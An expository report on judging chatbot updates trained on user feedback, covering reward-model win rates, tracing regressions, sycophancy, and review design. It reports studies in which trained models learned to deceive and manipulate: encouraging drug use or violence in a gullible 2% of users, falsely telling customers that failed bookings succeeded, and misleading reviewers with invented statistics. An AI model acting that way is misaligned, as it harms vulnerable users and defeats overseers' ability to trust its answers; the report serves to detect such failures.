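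The team had also seen training raise scores from a reward model built on annotators' judgements while users engaged less. For each new version, they computed a win rate, which is how often the reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's on the same prompts. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% on conversations with users but only 43.7% on internal ones, and in Meta's live test, the measure of how much active users engaged fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two kinds of conversation, as a warning sign.

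That alarm is sensible and takes little effort, though the 65% limit is based on a handful of releases. The alarm is also tied to engagement, since Meta judged version 12 a failure because people used it less. A version that kept people talking through flattery could have passed.

Nie and colleagues still use predicted thumbs ratings and continued conversation to help rank candidate responses, from which they pick training examples. *PushGen* (2025), which writes phone notifications, takes a similar approach. Clicks on notifications depend heavily on celebrity names and specific numbers, so training towards clicks risked teaching the model to invent facts. *PushGen* therefore uses a reward model to choose between candidate texts and leaves reinforcement learning for later. Choosing between candidates limits the damage because the system can only select text the model was already likely to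 write.

But it does not remove the damage, as an older experiment shows. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million public messages from BlenderBot, a Meta research chatbot. They trained a separate classifier to predict each of several implicit signals from the conversation so far and the bot's next message. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate messages, and the researchers kept the one with the highest predicted score. Crowdworkers compared it with BlenderBot's usual message, and a language model labelled unwanted behaviour.

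| Signal used to choose the message | Reviewers' net preference (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BlenderBot's usual message) | Baseline | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Reply of 5 words or more, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Reply of 5 words or more, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
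| Reply of 5 words or more, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The net preference is the share of comparisons that the new message won minus the share it lost. Only the gains for long replies and joyful replies were statistically significant at the 5% level. Choosing messages by whether the user would reply raised the classifier's average score from 0.957 to 0.999, but reviewers didn't like the resulting messages any better, and more of the messages were controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that these messages may have provoked people into answering.

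The side effects are less certain than they look in the table. With about 200 messages per signal, the rise in unfriendliness from 9% to 12.5% amounts to seven messages, which could easily be chance. The fall in controversial messages from 17% to 8.5% is better supported, but it may not be wholly good, since Pang and colleagues note that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects. BlenderBot is much weaker than current chatbots, so the percentages are of historical interest.

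All of these signals also made the bot seek information more often, in 41% to 60% of messages compared with 32.5% before, whereas Meta's hearts roughly halved follow-up questions. Timing probably explains the difference. The BlenderBot signals depend on the user's next message, which a question invites, while hearts tend to come when the conversation is over. Developers can therefore guess some of a signal's side effects before training from when in a conversation users give it.

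Developers could also avoid relying on a single reaction. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) builds on Meta's heart study by predicting several user behaviours over different periods. Developers can then see which behaviour a gain came from, and penalise it if it looks like reward hacking.

### Tracing a regression to its cause

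If a version gets worse anyway, the developer has to find out which part of training caused it. To trace a vague complaint such as "it sounds fake", the developer first has to turn it into something they can count. They can then count it across products and checkpoints, look for rewards or training examples that favour it, and retrain without the suspected cause.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless change in ChatGPT's language. After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. The team found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175%.

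A later analysis found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with the personality as without it. Some of this came from the personality's standing instructions, which asked for playful language. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI compared how the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored outputs for the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin". The outputs with those words scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

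OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet mentions increased by nearly the same proportion when it was off. The company thinks the habit spread partly because it reused the model's own outputs as training examples. Removing a reward does not remove the habit from examples that earlier models have already written. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and ended up with the same habit. This habit came from a style reward, but users' clicks could spread one in the same way.

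The goblin investigation offers strong circumstantial evidence, but OpenAI does not report training two otherwise identical models with and without the suspect reward. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) goes further, using an open model, OLMo 2. The model complied with harmful requests about 7% of the time when the user added an innocent instruction about format, such as a limit of 50 words, and almost never otherwise.

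OLMo 2's developers had trained it on 378,341 pairs of answers, each with one preferred and one rejected. To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri recorded the model's internal activity as it processed compliant answers and refusals, and took the difference. They did the same for the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair, then ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the first one. In many high-ranking pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

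They then retrained the model without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, which reduced the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced it by 78%. These results are evidence that the pairs helped cause the behaviour, which the ranking alone could not establish. A language model had graded the answers in these pairs, so the results are not evidence about clicks, but a developer could use the same method on pairs built from users' choices if it had kept the records.

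The most obvious cause of a problem may not be the only cause, or a cause at all. When one of Meta's character models began using too many emojis, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per response over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying emojis from earlier messages in the conversation. That is plausible, but the reward model could also have kept giving higher scores to a bubbly style that tends to come with emojis. Removing emojis from the earlier messages and training again would have tested their explanation more directly.

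### Was the fault there before the feedback?

Comparing checkpoints can show that a fault appeared before the training stage suspected of causing it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* used this approach to study sycophancy in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three model families whose developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training. The models learn first from a large body of text, then by imitating example answers, and then from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

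The researchers tested three models for three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning a correct answer under pressure, agreeing with a user's stated opinions, and flattering people who ask for personal advice. In all nine comparisons, the model's score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterwards. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest of these increases was 7.2 points, in Tülu 3's agreement with opinions. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose by only 2.2 points during preference training, but by 11.7 points in a later stage, in which developers reward answers that a program can verify.

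So most of the sycophancy in these models was present before preference training. Some of it may have come from the example answers they were trained on earlier. That stage used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and it included all the datasets that most strongly activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy.

This does not rule out preferences as a cause of sycophancy. In all three families, the preferred answers activated that pattern more than the rejected ones, so the pairs did push towards sycophancy. Larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so other people's preferences may have entered earlier through those answers. There was also sometimes little room for an increase. SmolLM3 agreed with users' opinions 91.8% of the time both before and after preference training.

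The study used fixed datasets for its preference stages and did not test live user feedback. A company that trains on clicks may repeat the process for months, with ratings from people who came to the chatbot hoping for agreement. Meta's experiment also shows that a signal's effect can depend on its weight, so a small change in one set of models does not mean that a thumbs reward is harmless at every weight.

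The study implies that a company should not blame its thumbs reward merely because the finished model flatters people. The company should measure sycophancy just before adding the reward, then train one version with the reward and one without it. If both become equally sycophantic, removing the reward will not solve the problem. If only the version trained with the reward becomes more sycophantic, the company has good evidence that the reward contributes to sycophancy, even if most of the model's sycophancy has other causes.

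## Designing a human review that can detect a regression

A company that has trained one version of its chatbot with a thumbs reward and another without it still has to find out which is better. Counting clicks would judge the versions by the same kind of signal that trained one of them, so the company needs people to read the answers. Reading thirty answers from each version would miss most of the regressions described so far, and a review of any size can miss faults that its designers did not plan for. The company therefore has to make most of the important decisions about the review before anyone reads an answer.

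### Stating the claim and sampling prompts

The claim "On questions about housing law, the new version is correct at least as often as the old one" is more useful than "The new version is better", which is too vague to test. From the specific claim, a company can work out which prompts it needs, who could judge the answers and what result would prove the claim wrong. It will usually want one claim about overall preference and several narrower ones about failures too serious to be hidden in an average.

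The prompts should come from real use, but a simple random sample would contain mostly everyday requests. Suppose 5% of conversations are about law, health or money. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would include only about 50 from that group. If reviewers preferred the new version's answer on 20 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 54%. That range includes 50%, so the company could not tell whether the new version was worse. It should sample that group more heavily, as in this invented review.

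| Invented numbers | Share of real use | Prompts sampled | New version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, health and money | 5% | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| Everything else | 95% | 600 | 324 (54%) |
| Raw total | | 1,000 | 484 (48.4%) |

The interval for the high-stakes group now runs from 35% to 45%, which is clear evidence of a regression. The raw total is misleading, because real users don't spend 40% of their time on these subjects. To estimate the result across all use, the company weights each group by its real share:

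0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 54% = 53.3%

The new version scores higher on that average, so a company that looked only at the average would release a version that is worse in the cases where mistakes harm users most.

If the company leaves out conversations from users who opted out of training, it may have to pay housing lawyers to write some of the legal prompts missing from its logs. Logged conversations also contain the user's replies to the old version. The company can replay the first four messages and have the new version write the fifth, but reviewers will not see how the conversation would have gone with the new version from the start. To find faults that build up over several exchanges, the company needs people to hold fresh conversations with both versions.

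Reviewers should also see the whole answer, because a review of opening sentences would miss a fault that appears at the end, such as a chatbot saying goodbye after each answer. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), a paper on measuring the quality of generated text, people compared 35-word excerpts while model judges read texts of 1,024 tokens, and the researchers warn that the two sets of scores can't be compared directly.

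### Hiding which version is which

Reviewers who know which answer came from the new version may favour it, especially if they helped to build it. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation systems on two Namibian dialects, describes the usual precautions. Raters will see only "Translation A" and "Translation B", in random order so that a habit of picking the first one favours neither system. Each session will also include 5 to 10 translations already known to be good or bad, so that the organisers can exclude raters who misjudge too many. The plan has no results yet, but any company could copy these cheap measures.

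A company can use answers of known quality to test both its reviewers and the review itself. It could mix in answers from a version of the model that it has deliberately made worse, for example by prompting it to agree with whatever the user says. If the reviewers rate those answers as highly as the normal ones, they would probably miss the same fault in a real update.

Reviewers can identify a version by its style even when the labels are hidden. Someone who spent last week reading answers that kept mentioning goblins will recognise that version at once, so it helps to include some reviewers who have seen neither version.

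### Choosing reviewers

The right reviewer depends on the claim being tested. A tenant who asks a chatbot about her deposit can judge whether the answer is clear and whether she would act on it, but it takes a housing lawyer to judge whether it is correct. An employee who reads the chatbot's output every day might notice that it has begun to praise every question, which the tenant and the lawyer are likely to miss because each sees only a few answers.

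| Reviewer | Can judge | Will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Whether an answer fits what they meant and whether they like it | Errors in subjects they don't know |
| Paid raters | Whether answers meet written criteria, across many topics | Specialist errors and anything the criteria leave out |
| Subject experts | Whether an answer is correct and what a mistake would cost | Faults outside their field, and whether a layperson could follow the answer |
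| In-house behaviour specialists | Changes in tone and verbal habits between versions | Specialist errors, and faults they have grown used to |

A company should test its reviewers' expertise rather than rely on their own descriptions of it. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people read sentences and decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Native English speakers recruited online who described themselves as experts in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, and those who claimed no expertise were right 69.0% of the time. Local students with relevant training, for whom English was a second language, were right 80.8% of the time. The researchers suspect that people didn't realize the recruitment site's phrase "English language" meant linguistics. A short test with known answers would have shown a company that the experts it was paying for were no more accurate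 than ordinary raters.

The study measured accuracy, but a gap in accuracy does not always change which system ranks first. *Automatically Suggesting Diverse Example Sentences for L2 Japanese Learners* (2025) compared how native speakers, non-native speakers and GPT-4 ranked systems that pick example sentences for students. The native and non-native speakers' rankings were closer to each other than to GPT-4's, although one rater agreed with almost nobody. Experts are therefore worth paying for mainly when laypeople can't see the fault. For questions of taste or clarity, a larger number of ordinary raters may do as well.

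The planners of the Namibian test intend to use about 5 to 10 native speakers per dialect from the community that would use the translations, instead of one or two academics, because they mainly want to catch translations that sound wrong or lose the meaning. They will publish the raters' ages, regions and professions in aggregate, along with how many regularly use the organisers' own product. The number of regular users matters because people who already use a product may rate it more kindly.

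### Writing the instructions

If a company only asks "Which answer is better?", each reviewer will apply her own standard. One will reward accuracy and another warmth, and the company won't be able to separate the two in the results. It is better to ask reviewers first whether each answer is correct, then whether it addresses the user's request, then whether following it could hurt the user, and finally which answer they prefer overall.

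Asking reviewers for reasons also helps. In *TransEvalnia* (2025), professional translators checked a language model's evaluations of translations one dimension at a time, and had to explain any disagreement with its evaluation of a whole translation. Reasons take longer to collect than scores, but developers can use a complaint such as "it agrees with the landlord because the user is one" to decide what to look for next.

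Google (2024) gives its search raters a manual of more than 140 pages. It has separate sections on fresh results and misspelled queries, and flags for pages that are in a foreign language or did not load. Chatbot reviewers need a similar flag for answers they can't judge, because otherwise a guess looks the same in the data as a considered judgement. They also need permission and enough time to look things up.

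A list of questions can't cover faults that nobody expected, so reviewers should have space for comments, and some should read a hundred answers in a row from one unlabelled version. Side-by-side comparisons in random order mix the two versions together, which makes it hard to notice that one keeps repeating itself.

### Measuring agreement

If two reviewers judge the same answers and often disagree, the instructions are unclear, one of them lacks the necessary knowledge, or the answers are difficult to judge. The company can detect such disagreement only if more than one person reviews some of the answers. The translators in *TransEvalnia* were professionals and did not know which system had written what, but only one of them rated each example, so the study could not measure how much they agreed.

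The share of answers on which two reviewers agree can be misleading. Suppose they each mark the same 50 answers as acceptable or wrong.

| Invented numbers | Second reviewer: acceptable | Second reviewer: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: acceptable | 40 | 3 |
| First reviewer: wrong | 3 | 4 |

They agree on 44 answers, or 88%. But both of them mark most answers acceptable, so they would agree often even if they marked answers at random in those proportions. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

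α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Observed disagreement is 6/50, or 0.12. For the chance figure, put all 100 judgements in a bag, 86 of them "acceptable" and 14 "wrong", and draw two. The probability that they differ is

2 × 86 × 14 / (100 × 99) ≈ 0.243

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.12/0.243, or about 0.51, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value is low because the reviewers agreed on only four of the ten answers that at least one of them marked wrong, as the table shows. Wrong answers are the ones the company most wants to find.

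Values in this range are common. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.57 among people who scored translations of figurative expressions from one to five. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, pairs of human raters gave the same score only 46% to 53% of the time, yet their alphas were between 0.67 and 0.72. Most of their disagreements were by a single point, and on a graded scale alpha can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

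Reviewers can agree closely and still be wrong. Two laypeople who both believe a confident misstatement of the law will agree with each other. In *M-GATE*, three model judges agreed with one another more closely (0.79 to 0.84) than any of them did with the first human rater (0.59 to 0.69). The company shouldn't automatically overrule a reviewer who disagrees with the rest, since that reviewer may be the only lawyer in the group.

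### Deciding how many answers to read

For a side-by-side comparison, the company first picks the smallest preference it cares about. Say that this is 55 to 45, and that it wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a preference of that size if there is one. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of comparisons is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk, the 0.84 from the power, and the 0.05 is the distance from an even split. Halving that distance quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Ties don't count, so if reviewers can't choose in 30% of cases, the company needs about 1,100 prompts. The prompts should all be different, because three people judging the same 260 answers provide less information than 780 separate comparisons.

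Many published comparisons are far smaller. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, nine people made 300 usable judgements covering all 78 possible pairs among 13 sources of text, an average of fewer than four per pair. The researchers treat neighbours in the resulting ranking as indistinguishable and use the ranking only as a rough check on their automatic scores. That is reasonable for their purpose, but two versions of a company's chatbot are usually close enough in quality to be neighbours in such a ranking.

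Better reviewers reduce the number needed. Suppose the new version really gives the better answer 60% of the time. Reviewers who spot the better answer 69% of the time would choose the new version in only about 54% of comparisons:

0.60 × 0.69 + 0.40 × 0.31 = 0.538

Detecting the regression takes about 1,360 comparisons if reviewers are right 69% of the time, but about 510 if they are right 81% of the time. These accuracy rates come from the pronoun study and are only illustrative here. An expert who costs twice as much as a crowdworker can still be cheaper overall, because the review needs fewer than half as many comparisons.

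The calculation is different for a rare failure. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in 0.5% of responses, the chance that n randomly chosen responses include at least one case is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 600. If reviewers recognise only half of such cases, they need to read about 1,200 responses for the same chance of catching one. To detect an update that raises the rate from 0.5% to 1%, with 80% power, they would have to read about 4,700 responses from each version.

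Reviewers need fewer responses to detect a bigger change in a habit. About 620 responses from each version are enough to detect a phrase rising from 0.72% to 2.8% of responses, as "bye" did in Meta's experiment. On average, the phrase would appear in four or five of the old responses and 17 of the new ones.

| What the company wants to detect | Responses or comparisons |
|---|---|
| A 55 to 45 preference, with 80% power | About 780 comparisons |
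| At least one case of a failure that occurs in 0.5% of responses, with 95% probability | About 600 responses |
| A phrase rising from 0.72% to 2.8%, with 80% power | About 620 responses per version |

But the last figure applies only if someone thought to count that phrase. If 15 reviewers share the 620 new responses, each reads about 41 and sees roughly one goodbye, which wouldn't stand out. A program could count every word in both sets and list those that rose the most. Among 20,000 words, though, about 1,000 would pass a 5% test by chance alone, so the company would have to check the most likely candidates on a second sample.

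### Fixing the pass rule

The company should write down what counts as a pass before anyone sees the results. If the versions are equally good and the company checks 20 independent topics at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one topic will show a significant difference. A team could then justify shipping or blocking the new version by citing only the topics where it happened to win or lose.

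The rule must also put the burden of proof on the new version. "No significant difference" is a poor standard because the easiest way to meet it is to run a small review. If the new version wins 45 of 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from about 35% to 55%. The difference isn't significant, but users could still prefer the old version by nearly two to one.

A better rule would be to pass the new version only if the lower end of the interval is above a fixed limit, say 45%. If reviewers split evenly over 780 comparisons, the interval runs from 46.5% to 53.5% and the new version passes. If they split evenly over 100, it runs from 40% to 60% and the new version fails, so the team has to collect more evidence. The company has to set the limit by deciding how much loss it would accept, which is easier to do honestly before it knows the score.

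Each narrow claim needs its own limit. For grave failures, it makes sense to count cases instead of preferences and to require a larger sample if reviewers confirm even one. In a product with a million daily users who each receive one response, even a 0.5% failure rate would harm 5,000 people a day.

### Harm confined to a few users

Averages are especially bad at showing harm to a small group. Suppose an update makes no difference to 98% of users but gives the other 2% worse answers every time. In a random side-by-side review, reviewers would choose the new version in 49% of comparisons. The company would need about 19,600 comparisons to distinguish that from an even split. If it knew which users to sample, 20 comparisons could reveal the problem.

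In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on thumbs ratings could produce harm of this kind. One language model simulated the users and rated the answers of the model being trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The model in training acted as a kind of therapist, booked tickets, advised users who were considering something harmful, and answered political questions.

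At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and told customers that failed bookings had succeeded.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic. Most users now rewarded sound advice, and as few as 2% rewarded encouragement to do what they already wanted. Descriptions of this minority implied that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage this minority and continued to advise everyone else properly. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else set the group apart.

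Standard tests mostly failed to reveal the change. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test on the trained models. Many scores did not change even for models trained entirely on exploitable users, and with 2% exploitable users the scores were no different from the original model's. This was to be expected, because the tests contained no sign that the model was talking to one of the 2%. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, so the tests would have falsely reassured a company that relied on them.

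In some ways, this simulation made harm more likely than it would be with real users. The researchers designed the exploitable users to reward bad answers, and every conversation received a rating, whereas real ratings are much scarcer. If 2% of users were susceptible and 2% of those left a rating, a million conversations with different users would yield only 400 ratings from the group, and real people would be less consistent. A model might learn nothing from so few ratings, or a reward model might generalise from them. The researchers acknowledge that they had no real users, but reply that only a small minority needs to respond this way. They cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people on factual and coding questions. The simulation is good evidence that standard tests can miss targeted harm, but it tells us little about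 how often products cause such harm.

Williams and colleagues gave a trained model two nearly identical conversations that differed only in the user's character traits, and it answered them very differently. A company can build a targeted review from such pairs. One prompt might come from someone who says she will check the answer with her doctor, and the other from someone who says the chatbot is the only one she trusts. Reviewers compare the two answers from the same version of the model and mark any case where the dependent user gets more encouragement to do something harmful. A few hundred pairs covering different weaknesses would test for targeting of vulnerable users more directly than thousands of random prompts.

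Invented pairs cover only the weaknesses that someone thought of, so the company should also review groups of real users separately. It could start with the heaviest users, people who discuss their health or loneliness, and those whose approval rose most after the update. The company can identify the last group without a theory about who is vulnerable, and if the model has learned to exploit some users, their ratings are likely to have gone up. But sorting users by vulnerability creates a sensitive record, which is a reason to rely on invented pairs where they are sufficient.

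Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting responses to the prompts used in training, since other prompts may not contain the cues the model learned to react to. In their experiments, a model judge could recognise open encouragement of harm in such responses but sometimes missed subtler behaviour. When they used a judge to filter harmful conversations out of the booking data, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them. Reviewers would miss this if they checked only for false statements, but would catch it if they checked whether the user got a ticket or an honest reason for not getting one.

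### Google's raters and its click logs

Google has used human ratings alongside click data since long before chatbots. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Shares Information About its Human Search Evaluators* (2008) reported that Google had thousands of trained evaluators in many countries, who judged single results, whole pages of results, and pages side by side. Much of what outsiders know about how Google uses ratings and clicks together comes from *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case over its search business. In internal slides published in the case, Google told staff not to discuss the use of clicks in search except with people who needed to know.

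The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described Google's search logs in its ruling on remedies. A log called Glue records each query, the results shown, and what the user did with them, including clicks, hovering and time on the page. Part of it, Navboost, gathers the clicks on web results. The court had found in 2024 that user data improved quality at every stage of search. Google also has human raters score the quality of its unpaid results.

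These scores are not fully independent of the system they measure. According to the court, Google trains a ranking model called RankEmbed on search logs and raters' scores. A slide published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) lists four more ranking components that use rating data in training. Like OpenAI's thumbs ratings, raters' scores are therefore both a training target and a measure of success. A ranking model could learn to produce results that look good to raters, though this risk is probably smaller than with thumbs ratings because raters follow instructions and have no personal stake in an answer. Google could reduce the risk by reserving some raters and queries for testing.

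Ratings and clicks have different strengths. The internal slides list relevance, page quality, popularity, freshness and location among the many aspects of search quality. A rater can judge whether a page answers a query, but she would struggle to say how popular it is, and she may not know that a news story has developed since someone typed the query. Clicks are informative about popularity and freshness, but much less so about whether the page is true.

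The trial also produced a dispute over what the raters saw. Google's expert, Edward Fox, reported that Google scored 3.9 points higher than Bing in March 2022. An opposing expert testified before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) that there was reason to think this gap was overstated. The Justice Department argued in its slides that raters judged results as they appear on a phone, which made Bing look worse, and quoted an internal Google document from 2020 that described the two as comparable on desktop computers. The court did not adopt this argument in its account of the ratings in the remedies ruling. Still, if reviewers see answers in a format that many users don't, their scores don't measure the quality of what those users see.

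It is also hard to know what 3.9 points means. Google's staff have explained rating scores by comparing them to the effect of removing Wikipedia from the results. According to Search Engine Roundtable, the search engineer Ryan Moulton says this comparison is only meant to give an intuitive feel for the scale, and that to his knowledge nobody ever ran the experiment. Google could easily run it by removing Wikipedia from a test copy of its results, having raters score them without knowing what had changed, and measuring how far the score fell.

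## Errors made by human reviewers and by model judges

A review can pass a version of the system that got worse or reject one that got better. Suppose the tenant's chatbot starts giving wrong answers about deposits in a more confident tone, and reviewers prefer them. The company then releases the worse version. Or suppose the chatbot becomes more accurate but also more hesitant, and reviewers mark it down. The company discards the improvement and may never find out, because no user sees a version that wasn't released. Reading more answers won't prevent either error, because a larger sample only reduces the effect of chance, and these reviewers would make the same mistake every time.

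### Wrong answers that reviewers accept

The main experiments on the first error date from 2023 and 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, so they are better evidence of how people judge text than of how often current models mislead them.

Reviewers are more likely to believe an answer that sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and gave some of them hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers marked 1,500 outputs for specific kinds of error. The researchers checked 300 examples of each kind themselves to estimate the true error rates, though they concede that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the assertive texts. A separate group's scores for overall quality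 correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, though this may be partly because good answers sound more confident.

A single quality score makes factual errors even harder to detect. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that a refusal to answer lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did. Asking about correctness separately helps, but reviewers' general impressions still affect their ratings. When the researchers showed crowdworkers a response to a different prompt, they rated it less factual as well as less relevant, although the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy separately.

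Reviewers also sometimes prefer a persuasive falsehood to a correction. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and generated replies to a user who believed each one. They compared a sycophantic reply, which agreed with the user, with a bare correction and with a correction that explained the mistake. To make the sycophantic reply as convincing as they could, they picked the best of 4,096 attempts.

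The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 preferred a sycophantic reply to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. This probably reflects a preference for detail as well as for agreement. The reward model usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers were judging someone else's mistake, and a user who held the misconception would presumably do worse.

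In both experiments, the researchers had told the models to write misleadingly confident or agreeable text. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), would produce convincing errors without any such instruction. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests.

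Reviewers judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes to check an answer against a passage, or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run. Training barely improved correctness, but reviewers approved more of the answers from after training.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training | Rise in overall approval (points) |
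|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 |

In the first setting, reviewers misjudged 58.5% of all the trained model's answers, more than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The model supported its wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations, and argued for them more consistently than before training. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that reviewers tried.

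However, the training was badly flawed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained the answer. The reward models received no passage at all. A model trained this way can learn only to sound right. When the critics repeated the Chatbot Arena setting with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the other two settings or redo the human review.

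This criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. But the reviewers did have the passage, and they still accepted most of the wrong answers. The flawed setup also resembles training on thumbs-up clicks more than training on expert ratings, because the reward model scored answers without the passage, much as the tenant rates her answer without having read the housing statute. The ICLR Blogposts critics distinguish paid annotators from users, and they accept that training on user feedback has misled people in real products.

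Newer evidence is thinner and comes from different kinds of test. Naveed and Fain's participants in 2026 still found the more accurate model less satisfying. Reviewers may be unable to compare the details of long technical answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tried having people compare pairs of answers from recent models. The answers were so long, and their subjects so varied, that the researchers decided not to check their main results this way. Their two annotators, one of them a specialist in code and mathematics, also said they could not rule out new mistakes in a revised answer.

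### Users who misjudge their own benefit

Users may misjudge whether a product helps them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues tested this with advice on personal conflicts. Compared with people who got less flattering advice, those advised by a sycophantic model were more convinced they were right, by 1.08 points on the study's rating scale (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.32), and less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.53 points (0.27 to 0.79). But they trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

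Feeling more justified may not harm someone who was in the right. But if she was partly at fault, the flattering advice made reconciliation less likely while raising every rating a company would collect. The advice made people feel more right, especially if they already viewed AI favourably. A company that recruits reviewers from its most enthusiastic users may therefore be choosing the people whom flattery affects most.

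Programmers can misjudge their own speed, which is easier to measure than the quality of advice. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19% longer when they used AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%) but thought it had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). A developer who wrongly feels faster will probably keep accepting suggestions and return the next day, and a company that trains on those signals will count her use of the AI as a success.

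The result probably no longer holds for newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that developers from the first trial who took part in a second took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but the results probably understate the benefit because, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study. Bowley says the study broke down because developers would no longer work without AI. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and is changing its design.

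Developers who feel faster today may well be right, but they also felt faster in 2025, when they were slower, so the feeling is poor evidence of whether they are. METR still considers developers' own estimates of large gains unreliable. In a report on its later survey, METR (2026) says the most severe problem with surveys is that people have difficulty with complex numerical questions.

### Better answers that reviewers reject

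Reviewers' bias towards confident answers also makes them reject good answers that sound cautious. When Hosking and colleagues told models to write cautiously, crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in ordinary answers, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. This comparison leaves out refusals, which became much more common. A company that taught its chatbot to admit uncertainty about deposit law could therefore get lower accuracy ratings even if the chatbot had become more accurate.

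Model judges may make a similar mistake. This possibility is central to a dispute about whether developers can improve a model using complaints that users type into a conversation, such as "that's wrong, I asked about Scotland". Both sides agree that such complaints are common.

Liu and colleagues took conversations in which users had complained and asked GPT-4o-mini to write two better answers, one given only the original question and the other given the question, the old answer and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two. It preferred the answer that used the complaint 48% of the time when it was given the complaint as well as the question, and 19% of the time when it was given only the question.

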